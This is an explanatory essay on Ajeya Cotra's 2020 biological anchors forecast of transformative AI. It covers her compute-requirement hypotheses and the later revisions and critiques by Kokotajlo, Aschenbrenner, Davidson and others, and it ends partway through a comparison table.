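# Was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast too slow? Objections and defences since GPT-4

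## How the 2020 report reached a median of about 2050

The biological anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), forecasts when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when somebody would be able to pay for it. From these estimates, Cotra arrived at even odds that it would exist by about 2050. The report was a draft, and in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the charts on their own.

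AI has advanced so quickly since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 that many people now think 2050 is decades too late. Some of them keep Cotra's method but change the inputs, because they think training transformative AI takes less computation than Cotra supposed, or because spending has grown and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra expected. Others think the method could never have produced a useful date.

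### What the model compares

Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 20–30%. At 30% the economy doubles in under three years. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the scale of the change to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra thought a model might bring it about either by replacing human workers across a large part of the economy, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering and so bringing forward some other technology that raises growth. Either way, the model would have to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person does, and much of the estimate depends on that requirement.

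The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The totals are large enough to need shorthand: 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and it is roughly the number of FLOP that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. TAI becomes affordable in the first year when

compute requirement in 2020 ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020 ≤ dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

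The compute requirement is the FLOP needed to train TAI using only the methods known in 2020. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods have since reduced the compute needed. TAI can be trained once the requirement divided by algorithmic progress is no more than the physical compute that the biggest spender can buy. Many forecasters prefer to multiply physical training compute by algorithmic progress and call the result effective compute. TAI can then be trained once effective compute reaches the fixed 2020 requirement.

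Cotra could extend existing trends to forecast computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She had no trend to extend for the compute needed to train transformative AI, since nobody had ever trained it, so she estimated that requirement using comparisons with biology.

### Six guesses at the compute requirement

Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She then asked how much computation it took to produce such a brain, which depends on when you start counting.

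The lifetime anchor counts the computation a person's brain performs from birth until peak productivity, which Cotra put at age 32. Her central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 1e9 seconds, so the total is about 1e24 FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, to 1e27, partly because machine learning systems need far more data than people do and partly because human-made things tend to cost much more to manufacture than natural ones. A further adjustment, described below, raised it to 1e28.

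For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted computation from the first neurons onward. She assumed 1e16 seconds of evolution and a standing population of 1e21 animals, each with a nervous system roughly like a nematode worm's, running at 10,000 FLOP per second. The product is 1e41 FLOP. This estimate is rough, and Cotra admitted that she spent less time on it than on any other hypothesis.

Between those two figures lie thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of Cotra's weight went into the gap, on three hypotheses about neural networks in which the brain fixes only the size of the model. They put TAI at about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, where a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training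 sets. Applying that ratio gave about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second, P is the number of parameters and K × P^α is the number of training examples, which Cotra inferred from how existing models scale. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the number of examples by some 74%. H is the effective horizon length, and it is the reason there are three neural network hypotheses and not one.

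### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is how much subjective time a model must work through before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts the next word, but may take subjective years when it writes a novel that is graded only at the end. Every training example has to be that long, so training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon. Going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute needed by about 30 million.

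Cotra tried the formula on a network that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Suppose it takes an hour of play to tell whether the learning worked, and the network is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at the 2020 price of about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had paid that much to train such a network.

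Cotra thought the horizon for TAI itself could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the model. The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers could write down a learning rule as efficient as a human's, and thought they would more likely have to train a model until it developed its own way of learning (meta-learning). Humans got theirs through natural selection, where it takes a generation to test how well an individual learns, so a horizon of months or years looked like the natural default.

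There were reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward behaviour that they know will help later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn a long chain of reasoning by practising the short steps that make it up. Skills learned on tasks that take minutes may carry over to tasks that take days. OpenAI's Dota-playing system reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts twenty, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Several researchers told Cotra that predicting what comes next might account for most of the training compute, which would keep the horizon very short.

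Cotra split the range into three bands: short (1 second to about 17 minutes), medium (about 17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about 12 days to 32 years). The middle of the medium band is just under nine hours. She gave this band the most weight because she thought the shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, while reducing it to seconds would take much more luck.

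The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon but assumes a smaller model. Evolution searched over genomes rather than whole brains, so TAI might need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra was sceptical that anyone could design such a compact network soon. If it were possible, a network that learned video games quickly would have cost only a couple of million dollars, and nobody had built one. She still gave the hypothesis some weight because the genome might indicate how much has to be learned slowly.

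### Weights and the combined estimate

If TAI cost about as much to train as AlphaStar, roughly $1 million, some company would already have trained it. Before the weighting, Cotra therefore also ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% in the short-horizon one, and barely changed the others.

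The table gives the outcome, together with the rates of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
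| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would fall short. Cotra treated that case as no TAI this century.

Adding up the weights, starting with the lowest compute requirement, shows why the combined median is near 1e35. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses hold 35% between them, and half of the medium-horizon weight brings the total to 50%. This puts the combined median near the medium-horizon median of 3e34, but only roughly, because all six distributions are wide and overlap. The exotic anchors at either end matter much less than the attention they attract suggests. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, argues that dropping every hypothesis except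 the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecast.

### Where the algorithmic rate came from

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the network that set the standard in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six, the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Linear programming software improved at a similar pace over a longer period, with the computation it needed halving every 13 months.

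Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three and a half years, for reasons given in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score, so many researchers could work directly on improving it. They could not do this for TAI because no such system existed to measure, so progress would have to come from work on other problems. TAI might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before the total compute needed to train it fell by half. These reasons are sensible but don't determine a specific rate. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" about how far to adjust, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. Cotra also warned at the start of the passage that the estimate rested on "very little research" and had received less thought than hardware prices, spending or the 2020 compute requirement.

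### The medium-horizon hypothesis in 2040

The medium-horizon hypothesis is the best example because it has the most weight. Its median requirement in 2020 is 3e34 FLOP. The requirement halves every two years as algorithms improve, so by 2040 it has fallen by a factor of about 1,000, to 3e31 FLOP. Cotra capped the reduction for this hypothesis at that factor, so better algorithms don't lower the requirement any further.

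To estimate the compute available for the largest training run, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, reaching about 2.6e19 by 2040. She assumed that spending on the run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, reaching about $180 billion by 2040. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit that Epoch AI traces to earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. If American GDP grew 3% a year, the cap would be about $380 billion in 2040, so it would not yet limit spending.

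Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives about 5e30 FLOP. TAI requires 3e31, six times as much. Affordable compute reaches that level in about 2044, a year or two after spending reaches its cap. After the cap, affordable compute grows by only about 36% a year, down from nearly 90%, so each further tenfold increase takes much longer.

The adjustment to Hernandez and Brown's figure makes a visible difference here. Had Cotra kept the 16-month halving time and set no ceiling, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about 33,000 by 2040 instead of 1,000, and the same hypothesis would have come within budget in 2039. (How fast algorithms have in fact improved since 2020 is a separate matter, and a large part of the later dispute.)

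### From compute to dates

If the ceilings are hard limits, the same arithmetic gives dates for the other medians. The lifetime requirement becomes affordable in about 2028, the short-horizon one in about 2036, and the genome one in 2043, just before medium horizon. Long horizon follows in about 2063 and evolution in the late 2070s. By 2036, most of the lifetime weight and half of the short-horizon weight together contribute a probability of about 14%.

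Cotra's forecast was close to that, with about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. According to Epoch AI, the full model, which uses whole distributions and not just their medians, gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, crossing 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimates had. Some later summaries give 2052 or 2053 instead.

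These are dates at which someone could afford the training run, and Cotra did not think they translated directly into dates for TAI. The model probably overestimates the chance of TAI in the near term, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay a project that had the money. It probably underestimates the chance in the longer term, because researchers would by then have had decades to find a route to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

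## Kokotajlo and Cotra: less compute may be enough

The compute requirement leaves more room for disagreement than any other input, because Cotra had no trend to extend for it. Someone who thinks she set it too high can keep the rest of the model and still get a much earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher then studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, took this position in March 2021, two years before GPT-4, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (OOMs are orders of magnitude). He had tried his own values throughout Cotra's spreadsheet and found that the compute requirement changed the forecast more than anything else they disagreed about.

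### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that in 2016 every computer became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas they really had up to 2020, but DeepMind can spend 1e35 FLOP on its StarCraft system instead of 1e23. He then asked how likely it is that somebody builds TAI by the end of 2020, which is the same as asking how likely it is that training TAI with 2020 methods takes 1e35 FLOP or less. Cotra's median estimate of the requirement was roughly 1e35 FLOP, so her answer would be about 50%.

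Kokotajlo sketched five projects that could use up such a budget. One of them, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times to the size of a human brain. AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. Kokotajlo estimated that OmegaStar would need at most 1e30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Its developers could give it as much practice on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam library and still have most of the budget left. They could use the rest to train it to predict text, images and video from the whole internet. Kokotajlo hoped that such a large network would pick up general skills that carry over between games, instead of learning each game separately.

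Amp(GPT-7) starts from a language model with almost a million times as many parameters as GPT-3 and almost a million times as much training. The public writes a library of functions for it, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones or clicking a link on a web page, and the developers train the model to use them and write more. They then chain these function calls. To check an article, one call picks out the factual claims, others search for evidence, and another compares the evidence with the claims. The largest chains would be agents that take in news, keep notes, and make and carry out plans. Finally, the developers run 50,000 of these agents for 100 million calls each, copy the ones that do best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. A reader pointed out that the arithmetic allowed only one token (roughly a word) per call, so the available compute would probably support much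 less of this than Kokotajlo thought.

The other three projects are a rerun of evolution, a much bigger version of engineering simulation, and a simulated brain. Cotra had estimated that evolution took 1e41 FLOP, so the rerun would have to be a million times more efficient than the original. Kokotajlo thought this might be possible if the developers started with large-brained land animals and bred them for intelligence, much as people bred dogs from wolves. He was less sure that better engineering simulations would change the world.

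Kokotajlo put the chance of TAI in this scenario at 90%. He said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for unknowns and for other people's judgement.

The simulated brain drew the most specific objection. Kokotajlo proposed to scan a brain, fill in the missing details with plausible guesses, and search through variations until one behaved intelligently. Simulating a brain for a year takes about 1e25 FLOP, so 1e35 is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied the same method to a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. A hundred generations of a hundred worms, each simulated for a day, would cost about $3, yet Shah had not heard of anybody getting a working worm this way. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes, unlike a human's, can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that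 even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost only $300. Kokotajlo admitted that he hadn't read enough about worms to say. He rated this project the least likely of the five to work, but still gave it more than a 50% chance.

### Why an answer of 80% moves the median to about 2040

Kokotajlo worked out how the dates change if a reader answers 80%. Half of the probability in Cotra's distribution lies at or below 1e35 FLOP. To raise that half to 80% without changing the shape of the curve below 1e35, you multiply every probability there by 1.6. In Cotra's forecast the chance of TAI reaches 30% a little after 2040, and 1.6 times 30% is 48%, so the new median is also a little after 2040, about ten years earlier than the old one. Kokotajlo's own answer of 90% raises the multiplier only to 1.8, which moves the median perhaps another year or two earlier.

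He thought this understated the change, because the distribution then drops abruptly at exactly 1e35. Someone who is 80% confident that 1e35 is enough should have the probability tail off well before that point, with more of it on much smaller requirements.

Critics doubted that the scenario is much evidence about smaller requirements. Showing that something can be done for a trillion dollars, they objected, shouldn't make anyone more confident that it can be done for a million. Kokotajlo explained in the discussion of *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* that if 12 more orders of magnitude would very probably be enough, the chance that six would be enough must also go up. When you rule out the largest requirements, their probability by default spreads over all the others in proportion. He said he was not predicting a trillionfold increase.

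A critic used two coins to show how this default can fail. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Spreading the lost 25% in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the second coin's result doesn't change the odds for the first. Similarly, the chance that TAI needs only a little more compute may depend on a breakthrough unrelated to the five projects.

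This affects the 2040 date, which assumes the added probability is spread proportionally. In the extreme case, where all 30 percentage points go just below 1e35, the median stays where Cotra had it. Kokotajlo replied that nobody knows enough to justify concentrating the probability there. He thought anyone who gives an 80% chance that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough should give at least 50% to nine and perhaps 25% to six. The critic agreed that smaller compute requirements should get some of the added probability, but less than a proportional share. So the argument supports a median before 2050 but doesn't settle how far before.

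A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, liked the question but complained that Kokotajlo describes what goes into the five projects and not what would come out of them. The reviewer noted that he never says what 50,000 generations of agents would achieve that 1,600 would not. GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for a small version of the same search, and nobody had tried it. Kokotajlo accepted that he had left readers to draw the conclusion themselves. He had been short of space and uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI, which was also part of why he wrote about 12 orders of magnitude and not six.

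He later described how even 12 orders of magnitude might not be enough. Language models might stop improving with scale, as an older type of network arguably had. He gave this about a 20% chance of happening within the next six orders of magnitude, in which case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail. Training problems might make a very large game-playing network worse. Or intelligence might depend on some special structure that only an even larger blind search could find.

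### Cotra moves her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. These were personal estimates, and she expected them to be volatile.

Her first reason was that TAI might not have to do as much as she had supposed. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and scientific research in particular. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research work. If researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist, an AI that makes their field ten times faster would cut that to about one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

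This lower bar weakened the main argument for long training horizons, which was that TAI would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra had seen little sign that models could learn to do this with modest compute. GPT-3 could start translating after a couple of examples, but it had already learned both languages in training and only had to infer the task. However, she no longer thought the first transformative models would need this ability, because an AI that speeds up AI research can work on tasks close to its training data. There is a great deal of code to train on, and code contains much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experiments that led to the result. Cotra expected efficient learners to come later, after less efficient coding models had sped up the research.

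She also added an anchor for "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed an average horizon of 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale. A language model's horizon is about one second, so the new anchor needs about 30 times less training compute than the middle of the old range.

Cotra also made two changes to her estimate of how much compute people could afford. In 2020 she had extended the existing trends in hardware and algorithms. She now expected that profitable AI products would attract more investment in both and speed up progress, and that AI might do part of the research before it became transformative. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, the product of three corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. In the medium-horizon example, that correction alone moves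 the date when someone could afford TAI from about 2044 to about 2040.

Some evidence suggested that TAI would come later, though Cotra thought it much weaker than the evidence that it would come sooner. She had been surprised by how slowly companies were turning language models into useful products. And in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that when you double a model's parameters, you should also double its training data. Cotra's formula had increased the data by only 74%. Because she bases the number of parameters on the brain, using more data per parameter raises her estimate of the compute needed for TAI. Several readers found this perverse, since Chinchilla also showed how to get the same performance with less compute. If you base the forecast on how well models perform instead of on the size of the brain, the same finding implies that TAI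 will come sooner.

Readers also found it odd that, in the new numbers, the chance of TAI averages nearly 4% a year from 2036 to 2040 and then drops to 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra argued that spending on training could grow quickly only while it was still small, so if tens of billions of dollars had not produced TAI by the 2040s, further increases would come slowly. She agreed that she might be wrong about exactly when this slowdown would happen.

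Cotra suspected that she had not changed her forecast enough. A larger change would make her original forecast look less reasonable, and she thought this gave her an incentive to update slowly. But she also faced pressure to shorten her timelines. Most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

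### The 2023 dialogue

In a dialogue published in November 2023 and written over about three hours, Cotra and Kokotajlo compared forecasts with Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They used a new milestone, the year when AI could replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, who by this time worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both still started from her 2020 model and a later extension by Tom Davidson, which lets AI speed up research before it is fully capable. Kokotajlo put the compute requirement a few orders of magnitude lower than she did, and he gave less weight to the comparison with the brain than he once had. He also thought nearly all of the training could be short-horizon. For example, a developer might train a model on 100 trillion next-word predictions and then on 100 million tasks that each last a million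 seconds. At about one second per prediction, the long tasks would take as much subjective time as the predictions, so adding them would roughly double the compute needed. If every training example had to last a million seconds, the compute needed would rise a millionfold.

Cotra largely agreed. Her default picture of the first TAI was now a language model with a lot of tinkering, and she said Kokotajlo was one of a small set of people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more correct than hers, both on how people would build TAI and on how fast progress would be. They still disagreed, mostly about how much work was left. Cotra thought models were still poor at learning new things on the job and at coping with strange inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems, but that this would take more scale and effort than Kokotajlo allowed for. He doubted that there were four orders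 of magnitude of training compute between GPT-4 and an AI that could do an OpenAI engineer's job remotely at ten times the speed, while Cotra thought four sounded about right.

The moderator, Oliver Habryka, asked why faster engineers would help so much if compute was the real limit. Kokotajlo answered that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms, and that his own team could go about ten times faster with such engineers. Cotra expected a smaller gain at first, but thought it would grow as the labs reorganised their work around the new systems.

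Their medians were nine years apart largely because they disagreed about whether AI would reach the milestone before growth in compute slowed. For a few more years, companies could scale up by spending more on existing chips. After that they would need new data centres and chip factories, and growth would slow. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. She pointed out that the gap between 25% and 50% amounts to a single bit of evidence. But a forecaster who expects AI to miss the fast period has to add years of slow growth, so a small disagreement about how much compute is needed produces a large one about the date. Kokotajlo conceded that labs had moved more slowly than he expected, though he thought this added a few years, not fifteen.

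Erdil doubted the model itself, giving it about a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. He said that if he trusted it fully, he would end up close to Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AI of this kind and would expect a much longer wait. In his median scenario, from 2023, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and individual labs would earn around $30 billion a year in ten. Models reached gold in 2025, after two years. By that December, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning $30.5 billion a year, according to figures Cotra gives on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Erdil had expected about that much from a single lab in 2033. But he doubted whether a system with such achievements could replace people across the economy, and neither milestone tests that directly.

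### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's more recent forecasts cover single years and specific abilities, so they don't yield a new median for TAI. Astral Codex Ten supposes that hers is now earlier than 2040. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where she now works, defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need for it, and rates each model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. (This differs from effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training.) The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored just under five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance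 of more than about 40.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In 2022 she had treated roughly this level of automation as enough for TAI, and had put the chance of TAI at only a little over 3% a year in the early 2030s.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were not always too slow. In a survey she filled in at the end of 2024, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. She greatly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion when the figure was $30.5 billion, though the baseline that the survey gave her may have been too low.

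About a month after making her software forecast, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (February 2026) that it already felt "much too conservative". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, could handle tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that after ten more months AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now expected it to handle tasks of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

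She added that the measure might stop meaning much at that length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a project of several months into shorter pieces. If AI could reliably do 80 hours of work, some agents might manage others and keep a project of almost any size moving. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Some forecasters, including people she considered more bullish than herself, had told her that a 10% chance of automated AI research seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. Full automation would still require better research judgement and creativity, and she thought it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But for the first time she could see no solid trend that ruled out its happening soon.

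## Aschenbrenner and later estimates: the inputs grew faster

Someone who accepts Cotra's compute requirement will still get an earlier date if effective compute grows faster than she assumed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in June 2024 that it was growing about tenfold a year. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, makes the case. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). His definition is close to the milestone Cotra adopted for TAI in 2022.

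### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner starts from Epoch AI's estimates of the compute OpenAI used to train three models: about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3e23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8e24 and 4e25 for GPT-4, released in 2023. That is an increase of about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years. The first jump was unusually large because OpenAI went from a small experiment to using a whole data centre. Aschenbrenner therefore projected future growth from the longer trend of about 0.5 OOM a year, or roughly a threefold increase.

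Aschenbrenner added another 0.5 OOM a year for better algorithms, based on studies of image classifiers and language models. GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, so he attributed only 1 to 2 OOMs to algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs in total over that period.

A third kind of progress, which he called unhobbling, doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It removes obvious handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned. For example, early language models had to answer a maths problem with the first thing they produced. Letting them write out their steps helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. On tasks that METR gave to AI agents, the basic GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. With further training, tools and software to organise its work, the same model reached nearly 40%.

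Aschenbrenner then extended the count to the end of 2027. He expected at least 2 more OOMs of physical compute from a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and thought 3 plausible with a larger one. He expected about 2 more from algorithms. His best guess for the total was 5, about the same as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years at his headline rates would give only 4, so reaching 5 requires either the larger cluster or counting the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

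Aschenbrenner also expected unhobbling to turn the chatbot into an agent that could use a computer and work alone for weeks. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which is what a person thinks in a few minutes, while several months of work would take millions of tokens. Researchers studying the board game Hex had found that extra computation during play could replace computation in training. If the same held for language models, using 10,000 times more computation for thinking would help about as much as using 1,000 times more in training.

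He also described how the trend might break. Developers had already trained on much of the usable text on the internet, and repeating the same text soon stops helping. He expected the labs to find a way around this, but saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall.

Aschenbrenner asked how much better models had become with each OOM and assumed that this would continue. Unlike Cotra's method, his needs no estimate of the brain. His chapter never mentions Cotra's report. Its closest reference is a link to a chart by Matthew Barnett that compares compute with biological bounds.

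An addendum to the chapter does share some of Cotra's reasoning. Aschenbrenner had once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI in the 2020s in particular. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty was about how many OOMs AGI would take, and that the world would gain more than ten of them in that decade. After that, spending would approach the limits of what an economy can afford, and specialised chips would have few easy gains left. If AGI didn't arrive during the fast period, it might take much longer. Cotra and Kokotajlo had reasoned the same way in their 2023 dialogue.

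### From OOMs to school ages

Aschenbrenner translated OOMs into abilities by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Another jump of the same size should then produce something like a PhD or an expert. He called the comparison "highly imperfect", but his date depends on it. Three points are not many to extrapolate from, and school years aren't a unit of ability. Another 5 OOMs might produce only a much better high-schooler, and the count doesn't show that they are enough to produce a researcher.

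Aschenbrenner's labels also depend on what you test. GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers at exams, but by his own estimate it could stay on track for only a few minutes, while a high-schooler can finish a project that takes weeks. He attributed this gap to "hobbling", meaning handicaps that could be removed. He may have been right, but the labels are hard to disprove if every missing ability counts as a removable handicap.

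Aschenbrenner never states a compute requirement, but his figures imply one. He estimates that GPT-4's algorithms were 10 to 100 times as efficient as GPT-2's, which puts GPT-4's effective compute in Cotra's units between 8e25 and 4e27 FLOP. Adding five orders of magnitude gives roughly 1e31 to 4e32 FLOP. Cotra's median requirement was 1e35, at least 250 times higher. Effective compute growing tenfold a year from GPT-3 would not reach 1e35 until the early 2030s. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date therefore depends on both faster growth and a lower requirement, much as Kokotajlo's did.

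His forecast still has about a year to run. In December 2026 AI can't yet do an AI researcher's whole job, but much of the unhobbling has happened. Models now reason at length before they answer, operate computers, and work as agents on tasks that would take a person many hours. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a deliberately conservative forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. AI has advanced quickly since then, and AGI in 2027 is now a serious possibility. If it arrives a few years later, Aschenbrenner's forecast will still have been much closer than the 2020 report's.

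### Davidson's model and the 2025 rerun

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended the biological anchors model in 2023. Cotra's version treats AI progress as driven by outside forces. A 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten explains that in Davidson's version, AI speeds up its own development because impressive systems attract more investment and AI does a growing share of the research.

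The second effect can become very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Suppose a developer spends 1e32 FLOP over four months to train an AI that can do software research. A tenth of that computing capacity could then run about 100 million copies. Even if the next doubling of AI software efficiency took 4 million years of human research, the copies could do it within about a month. Davidson reduced this effect with a parameter for bottlenecks, since some tasks still have to wait for people, chip factories or long training runs. His median for AI that could do every job was 2043. He expected progress from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them to take only about three years.

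In 2025 a writer whom Astral Codex Ten names as John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data. The version he used had predicted full automation in about 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements suggested that it was growing about 12-fold a year. Changing the growth rate alone moved the predicted date to late 2034.

Crox then lowered the compute requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, so a model at 2.5% would need a little over 5 more. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, further than the faster inputs did. With both changes, the forecast was late 2028, and Crox's average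 over faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

The lower requirement rests on weaker evidence than the growth rates. Crox thought any figure from 1% to 10% was reasonable for the share of research AI could automate, and admitted the figure was hard to ground in data. He at least started from what existing models could do, which Cotra could hardly have done in 2020.

### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

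Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, drew a simpler lesson from the rerun in 2026. He thought Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices, and that the forecast failed mainly because algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of 30%. He also wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 once you put in Epoch AI's numbers. But those numbers alone only bring it to 2034, and the other four years come from the lower requirement.

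Cotra assumed that each year spending would grow by a factor of about 1.4, compute per dollar by 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3, or 2.4 together. Alexander uses later estimates of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms, or 10.7 together. The table shows roughly how much each input matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's median requirement of 1e35 FLOP at a constant growth rate.

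| Growth rates | Effective compute grows each year by a factor of | Reaches 1e35 FLOP in about |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 2051 |
| Cotra's, with physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 2037 |
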